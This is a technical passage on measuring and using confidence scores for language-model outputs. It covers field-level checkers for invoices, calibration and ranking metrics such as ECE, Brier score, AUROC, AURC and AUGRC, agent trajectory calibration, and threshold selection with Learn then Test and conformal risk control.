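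Goh and Mueller built a checker called CONSTRUCT for database entries and similar structured outputs. It sends five parallel requests to a model (GPT-4.1-mini in their tests). Some requests ask the model to score the entire record, some to score each field, and some to list suspicious fields and then give an overall score. CONSTRUCT averages the results to get the final scores. Leaving out any one request lowered the AUROC by 3% to 6%, while adding more requests raised it by less than 1%.

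On all four of Goh and Mueller's datasets, CONSTRUCT ranked the outputs of five models, including GPT-5, better than a single request did, and better than token probabilities where these were available. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which developed CONSTRUCT, so an independent test would be welcome. Still, the result suggests that a smaller model can be useful for checking a stronger one.

CONSTRUCT gives the checker the same input as the first model. If text recognition has dropped a strikethrough from a contract, the checker can't detect it either.

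A checker that goes back to the scan can catch more errors. Text-recognition programs score how clearly they could read each word, and Kumar trained a classifier on these scores and on how well the extracted value matched the recognised text. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.692 for the model's stated confidence. Measuring blur makes sense because blurred scans often cause wrong values, but this kind of score won't catch a clearly printed number taken from the wrong place on the page.

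Kumar also had GPT-4o read each invoice with two different prompts. The first asked for a particular field, which makes the model more likely to supply a value even when the invoice has none. The second asked for a list of the values it found, which makes it more likely to overlook something. Disagreement between the two readings can expose errors that repeating one prompt would reproduce. Adding the second reading to the other signals raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928, but the test set had only 267 fields, about 71 of them wrong, so the improvement may be partly due to chance.

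Some checks don't need a model, such as the rule that an invoice's line items must sum to its total. A mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong, and the rule doesn't check the currency or the supplier's name. It would reject a correct total if the invoice included a discount that the rule doesn't account for. It would also miss the error if the model misread a line item and then calculated the total instead of reading it, because the wrong numbers would still add up.

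### From tokens to fields and records

A payment program needs a score for the amount, or perhaps for the whole record, but many methods score single tokens or complete responses.

To compute a field score, a program finds the tokens that make up the value and combines their probabilities. For the five tokens of $1,840.00, the average was 0.88, even though the one token that mattered had a low probability. The minimum, 0.55, reflects that low probability but ignores the other four tokens. The product, 0.53, also reflects it but penalises long values such as addresses.

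Averaging over the complete response is much worse. Suppose a record has 200 tokens, most of them field names and punctuation. If 199 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and one has a probability of 0.55, the average is still 0.996.

Averaging log-probabilities seems to discard useful information. Kumar trained a classifier on the average, the minimum, the spread and several similar statistics, and it had an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.705 for the average alone. The classifier also had the second reading, the type of each field and about 1,000 marked examples to learn from, so not all of the gain comes from better aggregation.

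Sampling methods can overstate uncertainty about one field when other fields vary. If a program samples ten records and a different minor field varies in each, no two records have the same meaning, and the semantic entropy is at its maximum of 2.30 even if all ten contain the same amount. Comparing the records field by field avoids this, but it is harder for lists because one missing line item can shift all the items after it and make them look wrong.

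Nearly every field-level method has trouble with missing items, because a line item the model leaves out has no tokens or value to give a low score. The sum rule or a checker that reads the entire invoice can catch the omission.

A second model can check the whole record in one request or each field in a separate request. Goh and Mueller found that a checker asked for a single overall score tended to overlook mistakes in certain fields. Asking for all the field scores in one request made it consider each field, but scores from separate requests ranked the fields more accurately. However, separate requests are slow and expensive, and one company that tried them on financial documents with more than 50 fields ran into its provider's usage limits.

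Some programs can only accept or reject an entire record, and many records can contain an error even when nearly all fields are right. In a test by Goh and Mueller, GPT-5 looked for 56 kinds of personal data in short texts. It got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the records completely right. If the errors had been independent, about 30% of the records would have been completely right (0.979⁵⁶), so the errors tended to occur in the same records.

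There are several ways to combine field scores into a record score, and they can give very different results. Goh and Mueller use the harmonic mean as one ingredient, which for n fields with scores S₁ to Sₙ is

n / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/Sₙ)

Low scores pull down the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary mean. The first column below uses the field scores from Goh and Mueller's example invoice, in which the date and total were wrong. The other two columns are invented.

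| | Scores of 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98 | Twenty scores of 0.97 | Nineteen scores of 0.99 and one of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Minimum | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.005 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

The bad field in the last column barely lowers the ordinary mean. It lowers the harmonic mean noticeably in a short record but less in a long one. The minimum always shows the bad field, but it gives 0.97 to a record with twenty slightly doubtful fields. If those scores are calibrated and the errors are independent, that record has only a 54% chance of being entirely correct. Only the product gives this probability, and it will be too low when errors occur together, as they did in GPT-5's records.

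Often the program needs only some fields of a record to be correct. A payment depends on the amount, the currency and the supplier's bank details, so a doubtful fax number shouldn't delay it. Similarly, the score for a long chain of reasoning can cover every step or only the important ones. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that averages the token probabilities over the entire chain and another that scores only the crucial steps. The first is simple but is affected by unimportant errors, while the second works better on long chains but is more complicated, partly because it must first identify the crucial steps.

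### How the methods compare

The table shows AUROC values from three comparisons published in 2026. The columns come from different tests, so only values within a column can be compared directly.

| | Invoice fields, GPT-4o (Kumar) | Question answering, Llama-3.1-8B (Li and colleagues) | Tool calls, Llama-3.1-8B (Li and colleagues) | Trivia questions, Qwen3-4B (Ou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
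| Average token log-probability | 0.705 | 0.760 | 0.832 | 0.821 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.685 | 0.545 | 0.731 |
| P(True) | – | 0.716 | 0.629 | 0.858 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.744 | 0.729 | 0.788 | 0.757 |
| Semantic entropy | – | 0.625 | 0.602 | 0.753 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | – | 0.810 | 0.932 | – |

To measure agreement, Kumar counted identical values, Li and colleagues compared the wording of the answers, and Ou and colleagues estimated how many different meanings the answers had.

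The average log-probability needs only one answer and no training, and it beats semantic entropy in every column that has both. Li and colleagues found the same on question answering for all four models they tested in full. Their comparison probably understates how well semantic entropy can perform, since they used only five samples and did not use the original grouping model. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy from a single answer's activations also did better than semantic entropy, scoring 0.810 against 0.625 on Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because five samples give a noisy estimate and training on many answers averages out some of the noise.

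Other results favour sampling. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compared several methods and found that semantic entropy was the strongest single method on both trivia and biomedical questions, averaged over models. When Ou and colleagues switched to a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, their result on trivia questions reversed, with agreement among samples scoring 0.815 and the average log-probability 0.628.

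The task can matter even more than the model. When Qwen3-4B had to solve school arithmetic problems without writing out its working, semantic entropy (0.511) and average log-probability (0.454) did no better than chance. P(True) did best of the methods discussed here, at 0.640. The reliability score that works best on trivia questions may not work best on a company's invoices, so the company has to test the candidates on documents it has checked.

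Combining scores helps when they miss different errors. Kumar's classifier reached 0.928 on the invoice fields when it used all its signals. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.825 for a combination of 31 signals and 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. In both cases, the developers of the combined method made the comparison. A trained combination also has an advantage over untrained scores because it has learned from marked answers.

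## How the quality of a score is measured

Every measure of a score's quality requires a test set, a collection of outputs that somebody has already marked as correct or wrong.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a program sorts the outputs into bins by score, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. It compares the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that are correct, then averages the gaps:

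ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |aₘ − sₘ|

Here n is the number of outputs, nₘ is the number in bin m, aₘ is the share of outputs in that bin that are correct, and sₘ is their average score. An ECE of 0.07 means the scores are off by 7 percentage points on average.

The ECE depends on the width of the bins. In an earlier invented example, 900 correct invoice amounts had a score of 0.97 and 100 wrong ones had a score of 0.96. With ten bins, all 1,000 amounts fall into the top bin. Their average score is 0.969 and 90% of them are correct, so the ECE is 0.069. If the bins are narrow enough to separate the two scores, the gap is 0.03 for the correct amounts and 0.96 for the wrong ones, and the ECE rises to 0.123. The ECE is lower with the wide bin because scores that are too low offset scores that are too high.

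Very narrow bins have the opposite problem: they make good scores look miscalibrated when the test set is small. Suppose a bin contains ten outputs with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9. The share of correct outputs will often be 80% or 100% by chance, and the gap between that share and the score will average about 0.07. These gaps don't cancel out across bins because ECE counts every gap as positive. Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins can even change which scoring method ranks best.

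The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the score s and the result y, where y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts. If k stands for a group of outputs with the same score, and a is the share of all outputs that are correct, then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

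- reliability = Σ (nₖ/n) · (sₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/n) · (aₖ − a)²
- base-rate term = a · (1 − a)

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower values are better despite its name. Resolution measures how much the share of correct outputs differs between groups, and higher values are better. The base-rate term depends only on how often the model is right, so changing the scores doesn't affect it.

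The table applies these measures to the two invented invoice scores.

| | 0.9 for every amount | 0.97 for correct amounts, 0.96 for wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.069 |
| ECE, narrow bins | 0 | 0.123 |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.093 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.090 |
| Base-rate term | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The constant score has the better ECE and the better Brier score, even though it can't help find any wrong amounts. The split shows that the other score's poor calibration outweighs its resolution, which is the highest possible. Recalibrating that score would remove the reliability term and lower its Brier score to about 0, while the constant score would stay at 0.090.

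### What the AUROC leaves out

Written as a formula, the AUROC is

AUROC = P(correct output has the higher score) + ½ · P(tie)

It also works for scores that aren't probabilities, such as semantic entropy (with the sign reversed), whereas ECE and the Brier score need a number between 0 and 1 that is meant as a probability.

A score can have an AUROC of 0.9 whether the model makes errors on 1% or 40% of outputs. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025), a study of programs that detect malicious software, points out that two scores with the same AUROC can also have very different numbers of errors among their highest-scoring outputs.

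Better calibration can come with a worse AUROC. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several training methods meant to make image classifiers better calibrated. One of them, label smoothing, trains a classifier towards slightly less certain answers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it lowered one classifier's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.82. A change in training carries this risk because it can alter the order of the scores, while recalibrating finished scores with a rising curve preserves their order. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found similar harm from methods designed to recognise inputs unlike the training data. These studies used older image classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

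### The areas under the risk-coverage curves

A gate's results depend on its threshold. To compare scores before anyone has chosen a threshold, researchers often average the risk over all possible coverages. They sort the N outputs from the highest score to the lowest and accept the first one, then the first two, and so on. If E(k) is the number of wrong outputs among the first k, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk:

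AURC = (1/N) Σ E(k)/k

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average generalized risk:

AUGRC = (1/N) Σ E(k)/N

Both sums run from k = 1 to N, and lower values are better. They differ only in the denominator, and that difference has led to a dispute about which area to use.

Suppose a model produces ten outputs and only the one with the highest score is wrong. The selective risk is 1/1 after the first output, 1/2 after the second and 1/10 after the last. The average of the ten values is 0.293. The generalized risk is 1/10 throughout, so the AUGRC is 0.10.

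Suppose the outputs at ranks 4 and 5 are wrong instead. The selective risk is 0 for the first three outputs, then 1/4, 2/5, 2/6, 2/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 2/10, which gives an AURC of 0.194. The generalized risk is 0 three times, 1/10 once and 2/10 six times, which gives an AUGRC of 0.13. This case is better than the one-error case by AURC but worse by AUGRC.

This example alone doesn't show that either area is wrong, because the case with two errors has lower accuracy but a higher AUROC. The following table is also invented, and its last three rows are a harder test.

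| Ranks of the wrong outputs | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.38 | 0.194 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

When ten outputs are ranked from most to least confident, errors at ranks 1 and 10 give the same accuracy and AUROC as errors at ranks 5 and 6, but about twice the AURC, where lower is better. Errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 give lower accuracy and AUROC than errors at ranks 1 and 10, yet a better AURC.

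Traub and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. They argue that a metric for comparing methods should always improve when either accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays the same. AURC fails this requirement because a single error near the top of the ranking strongly affects the selective risk. They consider selective risk suitable at one fixed threshold, but argue that an average over all thresholds should use the risk for any output that enters the system.

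AUGRC meets the requirement. For a large test set with accuracy a, it is

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

The AUGRC is half the probability that, of two randomly chosen outputs, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher score. For the 1,000 invoices, a constant score gives an AUGRC of 0.05, which is an average of 50 silent failures over all coverages. A perfect ranking gives 0.005, which is an average of 5.

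*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) proves that AURC is an average in which each error has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs with the same or a lower score. Errors with high scores therefore count much more than others. An error at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6 and an error at the median has a weight of 0.69, so the first counts nearly seven times as much. In AUGRC the weight is G, so the first counts about twice as much.

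The choice of metric can change which scoring methods rank highest. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scoring methods on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. The rankings under both metrics were stable across 500 resampled test sets per dataset, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a method had higher accuracy and better ranking quality than its rival but a worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors had very high scores. The images in those few cases were ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of these predictions may have been correct.

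Zhou and colleagues mention this criticism but don't answer it. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* gives one reason to prefer selective risk. A wrong output with a very high score stays accepted even when an operator makes the gate much stricter, so it makes sense to give such errors extra weight. The study doesn't use AUGRC as a main metric because it gives less weight to the risk at low coverage. In the study's tests, AUGRC and a variant of AURC ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That is compatible with Traub and colleagues' result, since two similar rankings can still put different methods first.

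The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the ten-output example, a gate that accepts only three outputs passes one error if the error is at rank 1, and none if the errors are at ranks 4 and 5. A gate that accepts five or more passes fewer errors in the first case. A company that plans to automate only its safest 30% of invoices therefore has reason to care about the top of the ranking, but it would do better to measure the risk at 30% coverage directly. When methods are compared without a planned coverage, Traub and colleagues have the stronger argument. AURC is still common, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a popular summary metric. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas, which takes almost no extra work.

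If several scores rate the same outputs of the same model, AUGRC and AUROC always rank the scores in the same order, because the accuracy in the AUGRC formula is fixed. AUGRC adds information only when accuracy also differs. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves a related result for two equally accurate models. One model has the better risk-coverage curve everywhere if and only if it has the better ROC curve (the curve whose area is the AUROC) everywhere. The areas under the two types of curve can therefore rank equally accurate models differently only if the models' curves cross.

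Both areas depend on the model's accuracy as well as on the score. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its score separates right outputs from wrong ones perfectly. With half of the outputs wrong, the best possible AURC is about 0.15, which is worse than the 0.10 that a useless constant score gets on the invoices. Researchers sometimes subtract the best possible AURC to remove this effect, but Traub and colleagues point out that the result still depends on accuracy.

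Scores based on a few repeated answers produce many ties, and a poorly written program may sort tied outputs by their position in the file. *ShiftGuard* (2026) instead uses the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that a metric based only on the order of right and wrong outputs can't distinguish minor errors from serious ones. Two systems that differ only in the size of a wrong payment at rank 4 have the same AURC, even if one payment is off by a cent and the other by $100,000.

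### Rare errors

If errors become rarer but the scores of correct and wrong outputs each keep the same distribution, the AUROC stays the same, even though the usefulness of the resulting warnings can change greatly.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong outputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones. With invented numbers, if 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the detector flags 80 of the 100 wrong outputs and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are wrong, is 80 out of 575, or 14%. In general,

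precision = d·e / (d·e + f·(1 − e))

where e is the error rate, d is the share of errors the detector catches and f is its false-alarm rate. At an error rate of 10%, the same detector has a precision of 64%. At 0.1%, its precision is below 2%.

The detector is still useful at a precision of 14%. The error rate among the outputs it doesn't flag is 0.2%, down from 1% among all outputs, and a reviewer finds 80 errors by checking 575 outputs instead of about 8,000. But six of every seven warnings are false, and reviewers may stop taking them seriously. To reach a precision of 50%, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

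Rare errors also make calibration measures look deceptively good. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a constant score of 0.99 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.0099. A Brier score therefore means little without the Brier score of a constant score for comparison.

Rare errors also make testing harder. At a 1% error rate, a random test set of 300 outputs would contain about three errors, far too few to tell whether a detector catches 80% of errors or 50%. Testers can add extra wrong outputs to the set, but the detector's precision will then be much higher than in real use, so they have to recalculate it with the real error rate.

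### Wrong labels

All these measures rely on the labels in the test set being correct. When few outputs are wrong, even a few incorrect labels can greatly distort the measured quality of a score.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and a score ranks all of them below every correct output, so its true AUROC is 1. A reviewer marks all 100 errors as wrong but also mistakenly marks a random 2% of the correct outputs as wrong, which adds 198 false errors. The score ranks the real errors at the bottom, but on average it ranks the false ones no lower than other correct outputs, so the measured AUROC is 0.67.

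Automatic marking can do the same damage when it marks correct answers wrong, as the exact-match rule did when it rejected "United States" because the reference was "American". Such an answer may deserve a high score, but the evaluation counts it as a confident mistake. This distorts AURC the most because AURC gives so much weight to errors with high scores.

Wrong labels can also make a score look better than it is. If the model that labels the test set tends to misread the same invoices as the model that computes the score, both will accept the same wrong amounts. The test then counts these amounts as correct outputs with high scores. More test data wouldn't reveal the problem, but comparing some of the labels with the original invoices could.

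### Length as a hidden cause

A score can appear to detect errors when it actually measures answer length. The probability of a whole answer, for instance, falls as the answer gets longer. If longer answers are also wrong more often, the score will have a good AUROC even if it contains no other information about correctness. Lin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Santilli and others that found this problem in common evaluations of language models.

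In an invented example, 90% of 500 short answers and 50% of 500 long answers are correct. A score gives every short answer 0.8 and every long answer 0.4. It can't distinguish right from wrong among answers of the same length, so its AUROC is 0.5 in each group, but its AUROC over all 1,000 answers is 0.74.

A score that only tracks answer length is still useful if long answers really are wrong more often, although counting words would work just as well and take much less computation. The problem is more serious if the link between length and errors comes from the marking. For example, a program that measures word overlap with a short reference answer may mark long answers as wrong because of their extra words. The score then matches the marks because both depend on length, regardless of whether the answers are correct.

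Averaging log-probabilities over tokens reduces the effect of answer length but, according to Lin and colleagues, doesn't remove it. A more reliable check is to compute the AUROC separately for short and long answers and compare the score with a length-only baseline.

### Calibration during a long task

Agent runs vary even more in length, and a score can be useful before the task ends, while someone can still intervene. Lin and colleagues therefore propose a trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). A trajectory is one complete run of an agent, and a checkpoint is a point in it where the agent estimates the probability that the whole task will succeed.

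The program pairs every estimate with the final result of its run, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then pools the pairs from all runs and computes an ECE:

TC-ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |success rateₘ − average estimateₘ|

Here n is the number of checkpoints, and nₘ is the number in bin m. The calculation needs only each run's final result, so nobody has to grade individual steps. Long runs count more because they have more checkpoints. Checkpoints from the same run share a final result, so the margin of error has to be estimated by resampling whole runs.

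Lin and colleagues tested four models and treated every step as a checkpoint. Two models answered the same 300 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several articles, in at most six steps per question. The other two did household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, in at most 50 steps per task. As a baseline, they fitted a simple model that predicted success from the current step number alone.

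| | Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 66% | 72% | 51% | 32% |
| TC-ECE of stated estimate | 0.125 | 0.248 | 0.209 | 0.650 |
| Estimate minus success rate, early steps | −0.10 | +0.25 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Estimate minus success rate, late steps | +0.29 | +0.61 | +0.42 | +0.83 |
| AUROC of stated estimate | 0.591 | – | 0.533 | 0.293 |
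| AUROC of step number | 0.562 | 0.495 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs. For Qwen2.5-32B, the estimate was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The pooled TC-ECE of 0.125 doesn't show the direction of these errors or how they changed between steps. Recalibrating all the checkpoints with a single curve left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, even though it lowered the TC-ECE to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect.

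Part of this drift occurs because successful ALFWorld runs tend to end early, so late checkpoints mostly belong to runs that are going to fail. Even an agent that always gave the same estimate would therefore look increasingly overconfident. This doesn't fully explain Llama's drift because, judging from the figures, its average estimate rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to more than 0.8 in the last ten, while its remaining runs were doing worse.

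Comparing the stated estimate with the step number gave mixed results. On ALFWorld, the step number was better in both calibration and ranking for both models. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that its estimates tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, so they ranked runs worse than chance. On HotpotQA, Gemini's stated estimate ranked runs better than the step number did but was much worse calibrated. For Qwen2.5-32B, the differences were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

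A fair baseline uses only information available when the score is computed. A run's final length is unknown while the run is still going, so a comparison that includes it is misleading. Adding the final length of each HotpotQA run raised the baseline's AUROC for Qwen2.5-32B from 0.562 to 0.645. Runs that ended after three steps succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 13% for runs that reached the limit of six.

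Recalibration on Llama's ALFWorld runs shows how badly a single metric can mislead. It lowered the TC-ECE from 0.650 to below 0.001, the best value of any method in that test. The AUROC was 0.498, so the recalibrated estimate was useless for telling successful runs from failed ones. It had become practically a constant, about equal to the 11% success rate across all checkpoints. (That rate is below the 32% of successful runs because failed runs are longer and contribute more checkpoints.)

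The ECE of a single step can be large by chance when the step has few checkpoints, as late steps often do, so reporting the ECE separately for each step doesn't fully solve the pooling problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, the worst step had an ECE 2.3 times the pooled value. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated score with the same number of checkpoints at each step, and the typical ratio was 2.2. They recommend also reporting the signed gap at each step (the average estimate minus the success rate), because it needs less data and shows the direction of the error.

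The evidence on long tasks comes from two fairly small models on one simulated benchmark. Gemini, the strongest of the four, was tested only on the short HotpotQA tasks, and its late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Late overconfidence appeared in all four tests, but each application needs its own measurement of how well a stated estimate compares with the step number.

### Choosing a metric

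For a gate, the most useful metric is often coverage at a target risk, which *When should we trust the annotation?* reports alongside a version of AURC. A company that tolerates wrong amounts in 1% of its automatic payments can compare scores by the share of invoices each would let it pay automatically within that limit. It should choose the threshold on one set of checked invoices and measure the result on another. AUROC or AUGRC is more suitable while the limit is undecided. If a clerk reviews the rejected invoices, the company also needs the precision at its real error rate, because that determines how much of the clerk's time goes to checking amounts that are already correct.

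When a later calculation uses the scores as probabilities, calibration matters most. A program that estimates how many amounts in a batch are wrong needs the average score to be right, so the signed gap is the first thing to check. If the program also reports a figure for each supplier, a gap of zero over the whole batch isn't enough, because the scores could be too high for one supplier and too low for another, making both figures wrong. The ECE or the signed gap, calculated separately for each supplier, would show this if enough invoices have been checked.

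A company that uses a hand-checked sample to correct a total can tell from that sample whether the scores are too high or too low on average. Calibration then matters less than resolution, because when the scores follow the errors closely, less remains to be estimated from the sample.

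## Using a score to accept, reject or escalate an output

Raising a gate's threshold lets fewer errors through but gives reviewers more work. A company that knows what errors and reviews cost can calculate the best threshold.

### Weighing an error against a review

Suppose a wrong payment costs the company €200 on average and a review costs €5. If an amount has probability p of being wrong, paying it without a review costs 200p on average. A review costs 5, assuming for now that the clerk corrects every error. Paying without a review is cheaper if

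200p < 5, or p < 5/200 = 2.5%

The rule comes from pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best way to trade errors against rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general form, in which a system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the loss from rejecting vary from case to case. A long contract takes more time to check than a short invoice, so the company can tolerate a higher risk of error in the contract before sending it to a clerk.

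The table extends the invented example of 1,000 invoices, 100 of them with wrong amounts, to several thresholds.

| Lowest accepted score | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Cost of wrong payments | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | €0 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 0 | €0 | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| 0.98 | 400 | 3 | €600 | €3,000 | €3,600 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 9 | €1,800 | €2,000 | €3,800 |
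| 0.90 | 800 | 20 | €4,000 | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 100 | €20,000 | €0 | €20,000 |

The 2.5% limit applies to each amount, not to the average of the accepted amounts. With a threshold of 0.90, exactly 2.5% of the accepted amounts are wrong, yet the company saves nothing compared with reviewing every invoice. The 200 amounts scored between 0.90 and 0.95 include 11 wrong ones, which cost €2,200, while reviewing those invoices would cost €1,000.

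Chow's rule needs calibrated scores because it compares a probability with a ratio of costs. In an earlier example, every correct amount had a score of 0.97 and every wrong one had 0.96. A gate that requires 0.975 would reject all 1,000 amounts, and reviewing them would cost €5,000, compared with €500 for reviewing only the 100 wrong ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of satellite and aerial image classification, shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which for invoices could mean one for dates and another for totals.

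When the number of reviews is fixed, the scores only need to rank outputs by how likely they are to be correct. If the clerk has time for 100 invoices, the program can send the 100 with the lowest scores, whatever those scores are. With the scores of 0.97 and 0.96, the clerk would then receive every invoice with a wrong amount.

### How little a small sample proves

An engineer who doesn't trust the scores' numerical values can set the threshold using a sample of checked outputs that weren't used to train the score. The obvious method is to choose the lowest threshold at which the error rate in the sample meets the target.

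A score threshold set on labelled examples often fails to meet its accuracy target. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this approach on language-model judges, which compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The answers were summaries of online posts, and the target was for the judge to agree with people on at least 90% of the accepted comparisons. The researchers set the threshold on 500 comparisons that people had labelled. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, this threshold met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Taking the scores at face value and accepting everything above 0.9 met it in 42%.

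The chosen threshold may have passed only because the sample happened to contain few errors. Even a sample with no errors proves less than one might think. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 accepted outputs without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3%. The engineer needs 119 accepted outputs without an error to show that the rate is below 2.5%, and almost 3,000 to show that it's below 0.1%. A single error among 300 accepted outputs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

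Only accepted outputs count towards n. If the gate accepts 40% of outputs, a random sample needs about 300 outputs to provide 119 accepted ones. The bound also holds only for a threshold chosen in advance, so an engineer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one needs another method.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. The engineer first chooses a limit α for the selective risk and an acceptable probability δ of picking a threshold whose selective risk exceeds α.

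1. The engineer lists the candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient before looking at the checked outputs.
2. For the first threshold, a program counts the n accepted outputs and the k wrong ones among them. It then calculates the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were α. This is the p-value.
3. If the p-value is at most δ, the threshold passes and the program tests the next one.
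4. At the first failure the program stops, and the gate uses the last threshold that passed. If none passed, the gate accepts nothing.

Suppose the company has checked all 1,000 invoices in the table and chooses α = 2.5% and δ = 5%. The p-values are 0.006 at a threshold of 0.99, 0.010 at 0.98 and 0.067 at 0.95. The third test fails because 0.067 is greater than δ, so the gate uses 0.98 and accepts 40% of the amounts. At 0.95, only 1.5% of the accepted amounts were wrong, but a gate with a true error rate of 2.5% would produce a result at least that good 6.7% of the time. The obvious method would have chosen a threshold of 0.90 and accepted 80% of the amounts.

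Testing several thresholds in a fixed order doesn't increase the chance of a mistake. The program can choose a threshold whose true risk is above the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. Without a fixed order, the engineer could divide δ by the number of thresholds, but this stricter standard usually lowers coverage.

The first threshold must accept enough outputs to have a chance of passing. If it accepts only 50, the p-value is 0.28 even if all 50 are correct, and the procedure ends with nothing accepted.

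Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, object that this kind of testing assumes the error rate falls as the score rises. They found that GPT-4's agreement with people didn't always increase with its score. This matters less for the guarantee than they suggest, because Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any testing order fixed in advance is valid. It mainly reduces coverage, since a group of high-scoring errors can stop the tests early. Jin, Tao and colleagues train a small network to rank agreements above disagreements, which is useful because it addresses this loss of coverage.

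### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction produces sets of possible answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends this method to limit an average loss.

For a gate, the loss L can be 1 if an output is both wrong and accepted, and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the generalized risk. From n checked outputs, a program chooses the most lenient threshold at which

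(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose the company wants a generalized risk of at most 1%. In the table, a threshold of 0.95 gives (9 + 1)/1,001, just under 1%, and a threshold of 0.90 gives 21/1,001, about 2.1%. The gate therefore uses 0.95 and accepts 60% of the amounts.

The extra 1 covers the next invoice, whose amount nobody has checked. The formula counts that amount as wrong and accepted, which is the worst case. If the next invoice is no different in kind from the checked ones, it's equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss can't exceed the average loss over all of them.

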